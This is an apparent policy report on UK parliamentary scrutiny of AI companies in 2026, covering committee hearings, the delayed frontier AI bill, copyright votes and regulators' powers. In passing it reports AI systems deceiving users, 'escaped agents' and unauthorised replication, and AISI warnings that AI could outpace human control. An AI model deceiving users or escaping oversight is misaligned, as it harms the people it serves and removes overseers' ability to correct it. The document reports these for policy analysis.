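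That same month the committee had much more success obtaining documents. Six4Three, an American software company, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained thousands of pages of its internal papers, which the court had sealed. When Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, came to London on business, Collins sent the Serjeant at Arms, who enforces the orders of the House, to his hotel. After Kramer missed the deadline to hand over the papers, officials brought him to Parliament and warned him that he risked a fine or prison. He then handed them over.

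In December 2018 the committee published about 250 pages of documents, including emails about companies that had kept special access to data on users' friends after Facebook restricted it for others. In another email, Zuckerberg approved cutting off a rival's video app. Facebook objected that the selection was misleading. An American judge had sealed the papers, but Facebook could not stop their publication in Britain because parliamentary privilege protected the committee.

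Parliament had not used the penalties that frightened Kramer for well over a century. The order worked because he was in London with the papers within reach, and perhaps because he did not know how unlikely the penalties were. A large AI developer with good lawyers would know. But a similar order might work on an AI company's former employees, investors or business partners if they visit the UK with access to its documents.

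### Earlier hearings with AI companies

Two of the four company witnesses in October 2026 had faced a similar question in 2023, when the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Rob Sherman of Meta and Owen Larter, then at Microsoft, about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether the companies could recall a model found to be unsafe. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reports that they almost entirely avoided the question. It was especially awkward for Meta, which could not take back copies of its Llama models because it had published their weights.

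Sherman appeared again on 25 February 2026, before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, with Ginny Badanes of Microsoft. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, he called the British government's strategy "a really thoughtful and sensible approach" and said that Meta does not build separate models for different countries. Badanes thought the main problem was fragmentation between national approaches. A few weeks earlier, several regulators had told the committee that they lacked resources more than legal powers.

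The committee was not persuaded that the existing approach was sufficient. Its September report concluded that those best able to prevent harm should have the duty to do so. Witnesses can influence a report but cannot veto it, and a company that gives bland evidence lets its critics have more influence over the conclusions.

### The letters of 22 September 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already studying Britain's economic strategy for AI when the warnings of September 2026 began. On 22 September it wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and published the letters the same day. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) describes this as an invitation, though news headlines called it a summons. The difference matters because a company that declines an invitation commits no contempt.

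Each letter contained ten questions. Infobae reports that they covered compulsory safety testing, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who authorise a release. According to the committee's announcement, the questions included whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, and what prevents competition from causing a "race to the bottom in safety". Another was whether companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deception, unauthorised replication and signs that human control was failing. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) reports that MPs also planned to ask what would make a company halt the development of a powerful model, and whether a regulator should be able to block a release.

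LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee wanted written replies before the hearing and confirmation by 29 September that a representative would attend. Written replies have an advantage over oral ones because a witness can honestly say in a hearing that he does not know a figure, but a company with a week or more to prepare can find it.

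Byrne wrote that recent warnings had shown British policy and international agreements to be "not yet fit for the future". Afterwards he told Wired magazine that he had wanted the session to expose the differences between the companies and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. The hearing should therefore be read as part of a case he was building, although the companies chose their own words.

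### The hearing of 13 October

The committee heard three panels in a deliberate order. Four former employees of AI developers appeared first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns, and that MPs immediately put their evidence to the companies. Officials, including the director of AISI, appeared last.

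Former employees know which questions a company would find hard to answer, and a company witness who speaks straight after them cannot easily dismiss them as uninformed. Here they described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Such evidence is limited because people who resign in protest are not representative of a company's staff, and those who have left cannot speak for its current practice.

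#### Whether the rules should be binding

The four companies split evenly. Lord Booth-Smith, who heads Anthropic's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said without qualification that the rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. He is a former chief of staff to Rishi Sunak and a member of the House of Lords. A Commons committee cannot order a peer to attend, so he appeared voluntarily.

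Tom Duff Gordon, who holds the equivalent post at OpenAI, was more cautious. He told MPs that some elements should be mandatory, beginning with incident reporting, and he supported an international convention. He did not think relying entirely on voluntary commitments was a good long-term plan for the most advanced models. Incident reporting, the measure he put first, would cause a developer some embarrassment but would still let it decide whether to release a model. A power to block a release would be a much larger concession, and his support for "some elements" did not commit OpenAI to it.

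Google DeepMind and Meta did not join them. When MPs asked Larter, by then in charge of public policy at Google DeepMind, whether he supported a binding legal framework, he replied that the company's priority was to work on standards, which are agreed technical methods for tasks such as measuring a model's ability to help with hacking. A law could require companies to follow such standards, so his answer was compatible with either supporting or opposing a binding framework. Sherman, for Meta, said Britain was not starting from scratch because it already had regulators for particular sectors. That argument does not address models still in development.

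Hassabis had publicly endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown a month earlier, but his company's witness, Larter, would not back a law that could enforce one. These positions do not necessarily conflict, since Amodei had proposed that companies coordinate on standards, and Larter may have been defending that approach. But MPs could reasonably conclude that they could not use a chief executive's support for caution to predict what legislation the company would accept.

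#### Withdrawing a dangerous model

MPs asked what would happen if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or AISI warned a company that its model was dangerous. *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports the replies. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would check such a warning immediately and treat it as a matter of the highest importance, and that if OpenAI controlled the model, it could pause training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would take the model off the market if any of the agencies presented convincing evidence.

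These answers are more useful than those Baroness Stowell received in 2023, but both are heavily qualified. Anthropic would itself decide whether the evidence was convincing, and OpenAI said what it could do without promising to do it. Both witnesses added that a developer does not always control its models, because other companies may be running them on their own computers. Open-weight models are even harder to control, since anyone may hold a copy.

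When the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company cut off every customer. This showed that a developer can withdraw a major model quickly if a government can compel it to. The British agencies in the MPs' question would have had to persuade the company first.

#### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Duff Gordon told the committee that OpenAI took safety seriously and was "not racing to the bottom". His best evidence was that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks earlier. "We found it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment," he said, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Refusing here means turning down harmful requests, and alignment means training a model to act as people intend.

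The cancellation was already public and, according to Fladgate, had led President Trump and the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, to convene a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies. The committee obtained an explanation that differed somewhat from earlier accounts, which had focused on the model's skill at lying to users. The two are compatible because lying is a failure of alignment, but refusing too little is a separate fault that criminals could exploit directly.

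He did not say what standard he meant by "enough". A standard that MPs could apply to the next model would have helped them most. The cancellation also does not resolve the committee's question about competition, because nothing would have prevented a rival from launching a model with the same faults the following week.

#### Risks the companies acknowledged

Booth-Smith told MPs that Anthropic believed its deployed models were safe and had protections in place. He said the immediate danger was in cybersecurity, where Mythos was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month. He also accepted that models could do real harm if they helped people create biological or chemical weapons.

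Nearby on the same day, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Among the possible misuses of AI, he gave the most weight to its potential to transform biological weapons, though he said nothing of the kind had yet happened. The committee later cited his speech in the opening pages of its report. A company and the security service had named the same danger within hours of each other, which is fairly unusual and made the position of the officials on the third panel harder to defend. They conceded that the testing regime was voluntary. By Byrne's account, they also admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act.

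### The New York comparison

Eight days before the London session, the New York City Council had questioned the same four companies. Its Speaker, Julie Menin, had a power that Byrne lacked in practice, because an American legislative body can issue a subpoena, a formal order to give evidence, and ask a court to enforce it. Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened them with one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Meta had confirmed its attendance in late September. Elon Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, did not appear even though the city had subpoenaed SpaceX. The Business Committee had not invited SpaceXAI.

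The people who came were somewhat different kinds of witness. The list below combines the London addressees Koopman names with the New York witnesses Ya Libnan names.

| Company | London letter addressed to | Witness in London | Witness in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tom Duff Gordon, regional policy head | Tom Duff Gordon | Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations |
| Anthropic | Pip White, head of UK and Ireland | Lord Booth-Smith, regional policy head | Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team |
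| Google / Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice-president | Owen Larter, public policy | Alice Friend, director of AI and emerging technology policy |
| Meta | Derya Matras, regional vice-president | Rob Sherman, policy | Shane Cahill, AI policy director for legislation |

Duff Gordon was the only recipient of the committee's letters who gave evidence himself. The committee had asked for "an appropriate representative", so the companies could choose whom to send, and all four sent someone whose job is to deal with governments. In New York, one witness worked on the models. This was Graham, whose team at Anthropic looks for dangerous capabilities, so he could speak from experience about measuring them.

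The New York witnesses testified under oath. Menin asked them to promise not to release a model that had failed an internal test or an evaluation by outside evaluators the company had not chosen. ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026) reports Dwyer's reply that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe, and that it had delayed releases before and would do so again if necessary. This answer relied on OpenAI's own judgement of safety and did not commit the company to withholding a model that failed an outside evaluation.

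The council also got no clear answer when it asked how likely a catastrophe was. Graham said Anthropic had worked for four years on quantifying risks and had published estimates for certain threats, but he called the process intricate. Cahill did not want to be imprecise. Friend said there was no scientific basis rigorous enough to assign precise probabilities to some catastrophic risks. Menin concluded that no company could quantify the risk and called the answers "troubling at best". She also did not get a direct answer about who is liable when a model causes serious financial harm or a death.

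An oath deters false statements but does little to prevent vague ones, so New York's stronger powers made more difference to attendance than to the answers. Even on attendance the result was mixed, since all four companies invited in London came without being compelled, while Musk's company did not appear in New York. By October the companies probably thought that failing to appear would harm them more than a difficult session, especially in the UK, where ministers were deciding whether to legislate.

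The council members who heard the witnesses could also put pressure on developers by voting on rules of their own, whereas a select committee can only recommend that the government introduce rules. According to The Indian Express, the council was considering proposals to require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and to give whistleblowers a share of the fines from companies that break the law.

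### What the October hearing obtained

Headlines made the evidence seem newer than it was. Dwyer had accepted in New York the previous week that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were insufficient, and OpenAI's answer in London repeated that position with more detail about incident reporting. Anthropic's leaders had been asking for common safety rules since September. Sherman's praise for Britain's existing regulators resembled his evidence in February.

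The most valuable new information was how the companies differed. After 13 October there was a public record that two of the four accepted the principle of binding rules, and that the other two, Google DeepMind and Meta, had passed up a direct opportunity to do so. Before that, ministers could believe that developers were broadly for or against regulation, depending on which ones they had met most recently. The record weakened the argument that a law would drive the industry away, since part of the industry was asking for one. It also left Google DeepMind and Meta with their responses to explain at any later hearing.

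The conditions attached to withdrawing a model were probably the second most useful result. Neither company had much reason to disclose that it might be unable to switch off its own product, and *Guardrails for growth* later listed the release of models that nobody can recall among the gaps in British safeguards. The officials' admissions about testing were also useful, although they confirmed what critics had long said.

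The committee did not obtain the documents it needed to check the evidence it heard. The companies kept OpenAI's test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's internal assessments of Mythos and the thresholds that each company applies. MPs could have ordered a witness in London to produce this material, but he might well have replied that it was in California and that he had no authority over it. The House would then have had to either back down or revive nineteenth-century penalties. A committee of eleven MPs with a small staff would also struggle to interpret raw test results without AISI's help.

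The committee also could not make an assurance binding. If MI5 warned Anthropic next year and the company found the evidence unconvincing, Booth-Smith's words to MPs would not give anyone in Britain the right to overrule it. The committee could call him back and ask why, which is a sanction in Bovens's broad sense. That might be unpleasant for a company that markets itself as trustworthy, but it would matter very little to one that cares less about its reputation with British MPs.

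### After the hearing

The day after the session, the Business Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance. It will stay open, whereas inquiries normally end with a single report, after which witnesses can expect the committee to move on. The committee plans to publish focused reports, track the commitments that companies and ministers make, and return to questions they have not answered. It also said it would compare the evidence with the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including companies' procedures for testing and for reporting incidents. Repeated questioning is one of the few ways a committee can discourage evasive answers, but the plan depends on MPs staying interested after public attention has moved elsewhere.

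The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing, and called for a binding law. It also acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The committee had a Labour majority, so its conclusion that the government's policy left serious gaps was harder for Labour ministers to dismiss than criticism from the opposition.

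On 30 November Andy Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the MPs who chair the other committees question the Prime Minister. He read out passages from a letter that AISI had sent him that weekend. In it, AISI warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that, if nothing changed, AI might improve too quickly for people to supervise and control it, though AISI was highly uncertain about this. Burnham also disclosed that attackers had probably used AI tools to carry out a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Lynch and Corbett report in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that he told MPs public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

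Burnham had evidently come prepared to say this, and Downing Street was publicising his views on AI the same day. The committee gave him an opportunity to disclose the information more than it forced him to. Still, the public learned from a letter that the government's own experts feared a loss of control, and AISI's staff could not have published that letter on their own authority. Ministers have until about 18 January 2027 to reply to the Business Committee's report.

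## Questions, amendments and the promised AI bill

A select committee can recommend a law, but only ministers can put a government bill before Parliament, and they control most of the Commons' time for debating bills. MPs and peers who want binding rules for AI developers therefore have to press the government to act. Labour promised such rules in 2024, while in opposition, but has now governed for almost two and a half years without introducing them.

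### How MPs and peers press ministers

The Prime Minister answers questions in the Commons for about half an hour on Wednesdays. Party leaders need not give notice of their subject, so they can raise that day's news, as Sir Ed Davey did on 9 September 2026 when he asked about Anthropic withholding a model from AISI. The format also makes questions easy to avoid. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Andy Burnham replied in general terms about risk and invited "colleagues on all sides of the House" to join the government's discussions. A Cabinet Office spokesperson later defended AISI's access to models, but gave a test of an OpenAI model as the example.

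Written questions attract less attention and often get more precise answers. An MP or peer can ask about one narrow point, and a minister has to put a reply on the record. Feryal Clark's July 2025 statement on legal powers for AISI answered a written question.

An urgent question brings a minister to the chamber at short notice. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, describes how one in July 2026, about the break-up of the science department, DSIT, put pressure on the new government to explain its strategy and funding for AI. Backbenchers can also lead debates. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake used one on 19 November to argue that regulation had fallen behind the technology. On all these occasions a minister has to explain the government's policy but does not have to agree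 to anything, and the AI companies do not have to explain themselves at all.

Members who want to change the law themselves have two main options. One is a private member's bill, which comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. It goes through the same stages as a government bill but gets very little debating time, and in the Commons a few opponents can talk until that time runs out. The other is to amend a government bill, which is usually more promising because ministers want the rest of the bill to pass. The amendment has to fit the subject of the bill, and both Houses have to agree on the final text. If they disagree, the bill goes back and forth between them, known as ping-pong, until one House, usually the unelected Lords, gives way.

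### The promise and what became of it

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary code agreed at Bletchley with a statutory one. Developers would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* adds that they would have to tell the government when they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, and test those systems under "independent oversight". Kyle argued that politicians had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Andrew Griffith, a Conservative science minister, replied that Labour had no plan for balancing safety against growth.

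Kyle's pledge was specific enough for anyone to check whether Labour had kept it. The party's manifesto for the July 2024 election was broader and vaguer. Labour committed to "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The quoted passage does not mention test data. The new government weakened the commitment again in that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but did not announce an AI bill.

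That November Kyle, by then technology secretary, still expected to legislate in 2025. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give AISI more independence from his department. But his public emphasis soon changed. In February 2025 he announced AISI's new name and said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He still warned in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. By June he was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation until at least the next session of Parliament.

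Kyle moved to another department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced him. According to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*, the government had not yet published a consultation on the bill. A consultation would have committed ministers to very little, so its absence suggests that they had not decided what the law should do, or did not want an argument about it.

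The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no frontier AI bill either. Ministers instead announced legislation on "Regulating for Growth", now called the Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry on 8 July that he expected AI to feature heavily in the bill's provisions for sandboxes, which are trials in which a regulator relaxes the usual rules under supervision. His examples were clinical trials and self-navigating vessels. The bill is meant to make it easier for organisations to use AI, whereas the 2024 promise was to impose duties on the companies that build it.

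Burnham became prime minister later in July. Whittle (2026), in *Andy Burnham appoints UK's first dedicated AI Minister*, took Burnham's appointment of Kanishka Narayan as a sign that the government recognised AI as a key policy challenge. Burnham also abolished DSIT, the department responsible for the promised bill. Narayan, who now had a seat in Cabinet, had already been the minister for AI at DSIT, where he had been explaining why Britain did not yet need a law.

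### Why ministers say they have not legislated

Narayan gave his fullest defence of the delay at the hearing on 8 July, when the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard questioned him. He said the aim was for Britain to be one of the best places for checking models before release, and that a statute mattered only if it served that aim. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained access to unreleased models through a legal requirement. He said Britain had obtained it by building an institute that companies wanted to work with, and that anyone proposing a different method had to show it would not endanger this access. He was "not at all ruling out" putting the arrangement into law at some point.

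Maynard replied that the access was less useful than it sounded. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time for testing. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee details of what he called a "pretty full set of evaluations". He conceded Maynard's next point, that Britain could not stop a model from being released, but added that it could not stop capable Chinese models from spreading either, so it had to become more resilient rather than rely on containing the technology.

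The point about Chinese models is a good argument for better cyber defences, which Britain would need even with a strong AI law, but a much weaker one against placing duties on American companies that sell their products in Britain. Narayan's main argument depended on AISI's continued access to companies' models. He told Maynard that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test.

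By the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan was instead arguing that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on copyrighted work without permission risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. Even if Narayan had been right about the law, it would have offered little protection from models that companies train in California and sell in Britain.

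Critics suspect that ministers had other reasons. In February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the White House, press reports said that ministers had delayed the bill because they did not want to break with the new administration. In September 2026, Darren Jones, who had served in Keir Starmer's Cabinet, said that the government would want to stay "in lock step with the United States" partly because of AISI's special access to American models, according to Hughes, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In the LabourList article, a supporter of the bill blamed "competing priorities". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told City AM that every delay put people at risk.

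The most convincing explanation seems to be that ministers wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington and hoped for American investment, although no minister has confirmed this. It would account for the whole period, whereas the official reasons have changed several times while the decision has stayed the same. In 2025 ministers said they wanted a more comprehensive bill, in July 2026 they said they wanted to protect AISI's access, and by late September they were saying that existing law was strict enough.

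### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords in November 2023. It would have created an AI Authority to look for gaps in the law, make sure existing regulators took account of AI, and accredit independent auditors. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have had to appoint an officer responsible for its safe and ethical use. Anyone training an AI system would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used.

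The bill contained little specifically about frontier AI. It did not set a capability threshold for stricter rules, and the Authority's main job would have been to coordinate other regulators. Developers would have had to admit auditors, but the bill would not have given the Authority power to license models before release. Conservative ministers thought it too early to legislate. The Lords nonetheless passed the bill in May 2024. It reached the Commons just as Rishi Sunak called a general election and lapsed when Parliament closed later that month.

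Holmes introduced his bill again in March 2025, after the new Labour government had promised its own AI legislation. Ministers did not adopt his bill, and it had not become law when the session ended in 2026. It gave supporters of regulation a complete text to debate while the government had not produced one. But a peer's bill needs time in the Commons, and the government decides whether to provide it.

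### The copyright votes of 2025

Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, came much closer to changing the law. The government's Data (Use and Access) Bill covered matters such as digital identity and the sharing of customer data. While Parliament was considering it, ministers were consulting on a change to copyright law that would let AI developers train models on published work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, writers and newspapers objected strongly, saying that owners could not enforce their rights, with or without an opt-out, unless developers revealed what they had copied.

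In January 2025 Kidron persuaded the Lords to add amendments requiring developers to follow British copyright law and to disclose which works they had gathered and how. The government used its large majority in the Commons to remove them. On 12 May peers voted by 272 to 125 for a new version that would have required ministers to make regulations on transparency. The Commons rejected that too, citing financial privilege, a rule that gives MPs the final say on measures that cost public money. Peers defeated the government three more times by 4 June, most heavily by 289 to 118.

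Kidron offered different wording in each round, partly because a bill normally fails if each House insists on its position and neither offers an alternative. The Parliament Acts, which let the Commons override the Lords after about a year, do not apply to bills that began in the Lords, as this one had, so peers could have killed it. But few wanted to lose a long and mostly uncontroversial bill over one issue, and ministers knew that. The Lords gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law eight days later.

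The peers won new duties on ministers, but the Act does not require AI developers to disclose anything about their training data. Within nine months of the Act becoming law, the government had to publish an economic assessment of its copyright options and a report covering transparency and licensing. Ministers also promised to consult more widely with the creative industries. By the time the report appeared in March 2026, they had dropped their preference for the opt-out.

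The Lords can take some of the credit for this considerable change of policy, along with the musicians and newspapers who campaigned outside Parliament. They stopped ministers from weakening the law, but they did not get the stricter duty they wanted, which needed the government's agreement. In September 2026, Narayan cited copyright law as a reason for not introducing an AI bill, although his own government had wanted to relax that law.

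### Burnham turns to international rules

Burnham gave AI little priority when he took office. Lynch and Corbett report that he later told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. In late September he told the United Nations General Assembly that decisions about AI were "too important to be left to chance". He proposed that Britain use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree "a single set of global principles and standards". Hughes reports that officials had also told AI companies they expected full visibility of new models, and had threatened to legislate if they did not get it.

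President Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Burnham was also under pressure from those who wanted him to go further. Wingate (2026) reports in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain had not signed a declaration, led by Finland, calling for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory requirements before release. More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, supported the Finnish and Norwegian initiative. Jones called them Britain's "natural allies" and saw no reason not to join. Burnham answered that his G20 plan would bring such proposals together. There is a reasonable case for that, since the G20 includes both the United States and China, where nearly all frontier models come from. But he could have signed the declaration and pursued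 the G20 plan as well.

### The Liaison Committee session of 30 November

Burnham gave the fullest account of his policy when he appeared before the Liaison Committee. There he quoted a four-page letter from AISI's two directors, which Downing Street published that afternoon (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that people might lose the ability to control AI, and said there was evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. They were unsure whether this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

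They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This criticised the companies more directly than anything AISI had published about a named model, because every developer relies on those techniques. Burnham went a little further than the passage he read out, saying that recursive self-improvement appeared to have come "a lot closer in recent months".

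Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces the exchange. Burnham set out four principles, which his office calls guardrails:

- People must be able to control AI systems at every level, notice when something is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, and might work inside the companies to do so.
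- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The third would change the most, because it would let outsiders see a model during development. Its wording also matters most. Burnham told MPs that the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", but 10 Downing Street said in its summary only that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. AISI could argue that it already does this whenever a company agrees.

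Byrne, who had published his own committee's report 12 days earlier, welcomed the principles and asked whether the companies would accept them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its work. Burnham answered that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that "even they are becoming worried". He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before. His answer showed that some companies wanted governments to act, but he did not name any that had agreed to the four principles or say what would happen to one that refused.

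The Prime Minister also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Such committees settle policy between departments, and a reluctant department will find it harder to delay a decision with him in the chair. But they meet in private, so Parliament will see only the results.

### The Manchester Compact and the domestic bill

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on the four guardrails. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the date of the Manchester summit as 27–28 November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act.

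Asked by a committee member whether there would be a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill to follow them. He said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, offered ways to add requirements but did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. That bill sets security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It protects possible victims of a dangerous model, such as hospitals and water companies, but does not require the model's developer to show anyone its test results. Ten days before the session, the government had responded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' call for a comprehensive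 AI law by again stressing the role of existing regulators.

The argument for putting international rules first is serious. A British law has limited force against companies based in California, and those companies could hardly complain of conflicting national rules if the G20 had agreed on common ones. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not treaties. The Manchester Compact would not bind any company until governments passed laws to apply it, so Britain would still need legislation afterwards.

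The G20's recent record is also discouraging, because Britain will be asking for independent checks on developers from a group that has just agreed to regulate lightly. In September 2026 all twenty members endorsed the "Carolina Principles", an American proposal that favours regulation through existing authorities and discourages new bodies specifically for AI, according to AI Central's *A Look At The Facts*. The principles are not binding and allow new rules in "truly novel circumstances", which might include self-improving AI. Burnham also told MPs that "guardrails" was President Trump's own word, perhaps a sign that the American position had softened since the UN speech.

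On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, with a new regulator to enforce the rules (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026). These requirements are very similar to Burnham's second and third guardrails. They are not yet law and could still face American opposition, but the announcement weakens the claim that a medium-sized country must secure a global agreement before it can propose binding rules.

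### Pressure and events

Several commentators attributed Burnham's change of tone to events. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed largely peripheral to him in July, and Tom Ough's view in UnHerd that it took AISI's letter and the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get him "truly exercised". This is only partly right, because the attack and the letter added urgency to a policy that Burnham had already chosen. He had promised in September to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, and the attack came in late November. But that promise also followed a run of alarming news, including the escaped agents, the resignation at Anthropic and the untested Mythos 5.1.

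Parliament probably had more influence on the content of the policy than on its timing. Byrne said that the four principles echoed many in his committee's report, and the demands for incident reporting and independent checks are similar. The committee cannot take all the credit, because Amodei and others in the industry had been asking for similar things since September, and Burnham mentioned only AISI, the companies and other leaders as his sources. MPs' clearest contribution was to make ministers state their position in public. Without Maynard's questions in July, it would have been harder to show how quickly the government's main argument against a statute had failed.

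Neither pressure nor events have had much effect on the promised AI bill. Warnings under three prime ministers, two attempts to pass Lord Holmes's bill and five government defeats in the Lords have not produced a legal duty on any frontier developer to share a test result. If ministers wait for the Manchester summit, they will introduce a bill no earlier than the end of 2027, almost four years after Kyle promised one. They will then have to pass it before an election due by August 2029.

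## Regulators that can act against AI products

Ministers usually point to existing regulators when explaining why Britain has no AI law. Unlike AISI, these bodies can order a company to hand over information, and unlike select committees, they can fine it for refusing. The three that matter most to AI developers are Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety; the ICO, the data protection regulator; and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law. Their powers depend on whether a particular law covers what a company does, not on how dangerous its model is.

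| | Ofcom | ICO | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a company within its powers | Running a service where users share content, a search service or a pornography service | Handling personal data | Treating consumers unfairly, or restricting competition |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 10% of worldwide turnover for a large company |
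| How outsiders can start a case | Individual complaints; super-complaints from expert groups | Complaints from people affected, or from charities on their behalf | Reports from anyone; super-complaints from approved consumer bodies |

### Ofcom and online safety

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it quickly once they know about it. The Act covers only some chatbots. In February 2026 Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls outside it if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, and if it does not search several websites or databases and cannot generate pornography. The Act treats an AI image posted on a social network like any other post, but it may not apply if a chatbot makes the same image in a private conversation.

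Ofcom has strong powers to demand information in this field. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that Ofcom can require a company to produce data it has never collected. It can also require some providers, with at least seven days' notice, to let an authorised person remotely watch their systems and algorithms working in real time. It can send a demand to anyone it believes has relevant information, which could include a developer that supplies a model to a social network. Ofcom can make a provider name a senior manager, who may be criminally liable if the company commits an information offence and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

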